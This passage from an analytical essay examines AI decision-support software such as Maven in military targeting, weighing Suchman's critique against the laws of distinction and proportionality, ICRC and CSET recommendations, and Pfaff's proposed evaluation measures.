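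Simple arithmetic supports her. Suppose analysts label men in videos as fighters or civilians and are right 60 per cent of the time. Software that reproduces their labels 95 per cent of the time, with random errors, will be right about 59 per cent of the time. If it reproduces the labels perfectly, it will be right 60 per cent of the time. A test of the software against the labels would show an improvement from 95 to 100 per cent.

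Her evidence that the categories are bad comes from drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 3,341 deaths. It identified 52 of the dead as high-value targets, 190 as children and 534 as other civilians, and placed the remaining 2,565, or 77 per cent, in the category "other". These figures cast serious doubt on official claims of precision, but they don't show that most of the 2,565 were civilians, because nobody publicly established who those people were. The figures also mostly predate Maven, so they can't show that automated analysis makes targeting worse.

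### The case for decision support

Suchman concludes that automating the analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" such operations. Her argument doesn't support so strong a claim, because people without software also make terrible mistakes. The crew of the Vincennes misread accurate data from the ship's combat system. In Kabul in August 2021, American forces misidentified their target and killed ten civilians in a drone strike.

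People also can't read all the text that the military processes with Maven, which officials told Terrill is about six million pages a day. At two minutes a page, one person could read 240 pages in eight hours, so reading all six million would take 25,000 people. Most of those pages may not be worth reading, but one might contain information that could prevent a mistake, such as an analyst's note about a school.

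Minab is therefore a difficult case for both Suchman and the Pentagon. Images and public records can show whether a building is a school. Software might have caught the error if it had compared every target with recent images, or searched for schools as carefully as it searched for launchers. Suchman's argument is much stronger when an army classifies people by their behaviour. If officers treat a certain pattern of travel as the mark of a fighter, they can't learn from the travel data that they are wrong. They would need another source, such as people who know why the men were travelling.

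Even the remedy at Minab partly bears her out. Someone would have had to decide that the system should look for schools.

### What the law requires

The rule of distinction allows armed forces to attack fighters and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. A building's status depends on its use at the time. If there is doubt about a school, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires attackers to presume that it is civilian. A person's status can also change within seconds, because a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target. A classification that was correct when it was made, whether years or seconds ago, may therefore be wrong now.

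The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose that destroying a bridge would probably kill five civilians. Destroying it an hour before an enemy column crosses might save a town, but an hour afterwards it might achieve nothing. Software can estimate the deaths and track the column. However, the value of delaying the column depends on the commander's plan, and whether it justifies five deaths is a moral question that has no unit of measurement and takes contextual judgement to decide.

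Attackers must also take all feasible precautions, including checking what they are about to hit. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the US military clearly had not done so at Minab. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that decision support systems can help commanders, who have a duty to assess information from all available sources. But it says that relying on a single system's output to decide whether a target is lawful is unlikely to fulfil that duty. These views appear in the ICRC's observations at the front of *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel.

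The ICRC also holds that people must make the legal decisions themselves, even if software became better at telling fighters from civilians and more people died as a result of leaving the decision to humans. The law places its duties on people because they, unlike programs, can answer for a violation. But requiring a human decision gives civilians little protection if the responsible person approves a list without examining it, which the ICRC calls a "rubber stamp".

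### What the policy reports recommend

The ICRC wants users to be able to understand and challenge a system's output, check it against another source, and take enough time to deliberate. It is most wary of tools that recommend actions or make predictions. It also notes that armies have recognised slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties. Slowing down conflicts directly with the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. A force could partly reconcile the two by using the time software saves on clerical work to examine each target for longer, but it would then attack fewer targets than the software allows.

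Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, gives commanders more practical advice. It recommends that they:

- decide in advance where, when and at what level of risk their forces may use a system;
- train operators, and examine those who take part in lethal operations;
- regularly recertify the units that use it;
- appoint an officer responsible for AI in each unit;
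- record the system's flaws and its users' mistakes.

CSET also distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions of what people will do, for which accurate models don't exist. A certificate for tracking missiles should therefore not cover predicting an enemy's plans. Training of this kind could have corrected the belief that Maven would flag stale data. Commanders would still have needed someone to check how old each classification was, because training would not have updated the data.

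Pfaff argues that a good record is not enough reason to trust software that makes plans or predicts intentions, because a plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed despite bad reasoning. He proposes judging how well the people and software together fit their environment. His measures cover how the system represents the situation, how plausible and consistent its explanations are, how clearly it shows its uncertainty, and whether feedback improves later decisions.

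Most of these measures need more work before anyone could use them to reject a system. For detecting anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of alerts that are real, with recall, the share of real anomalies that trigger an alert:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system with 90 per cent recall and 30 per cent precision has an F1 score of 0.45, the same as a system with 30 per cent recall and 90 per cent precision. Most of the first system's alerts are false, while the second system misses most of what it should detect, so a commander would need to see both recall and precision.

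Pfaff also wants to assess whether the system's output helps commanders interpret what is happening, which comes close to measuring situation awareness. But he would judge this partly by whether the output leads to actions that commanders and their staffs consider effective, and people who share a mistaken picture will probably approve of the actions that follow from it. Using SAGAT in an exercise would be a harder test. The evaluators would plant a few outdated classifications among the targets, then freeze the exercise and ask the commander what the next target was, when someone had last checked it, and who was likely to be inside.
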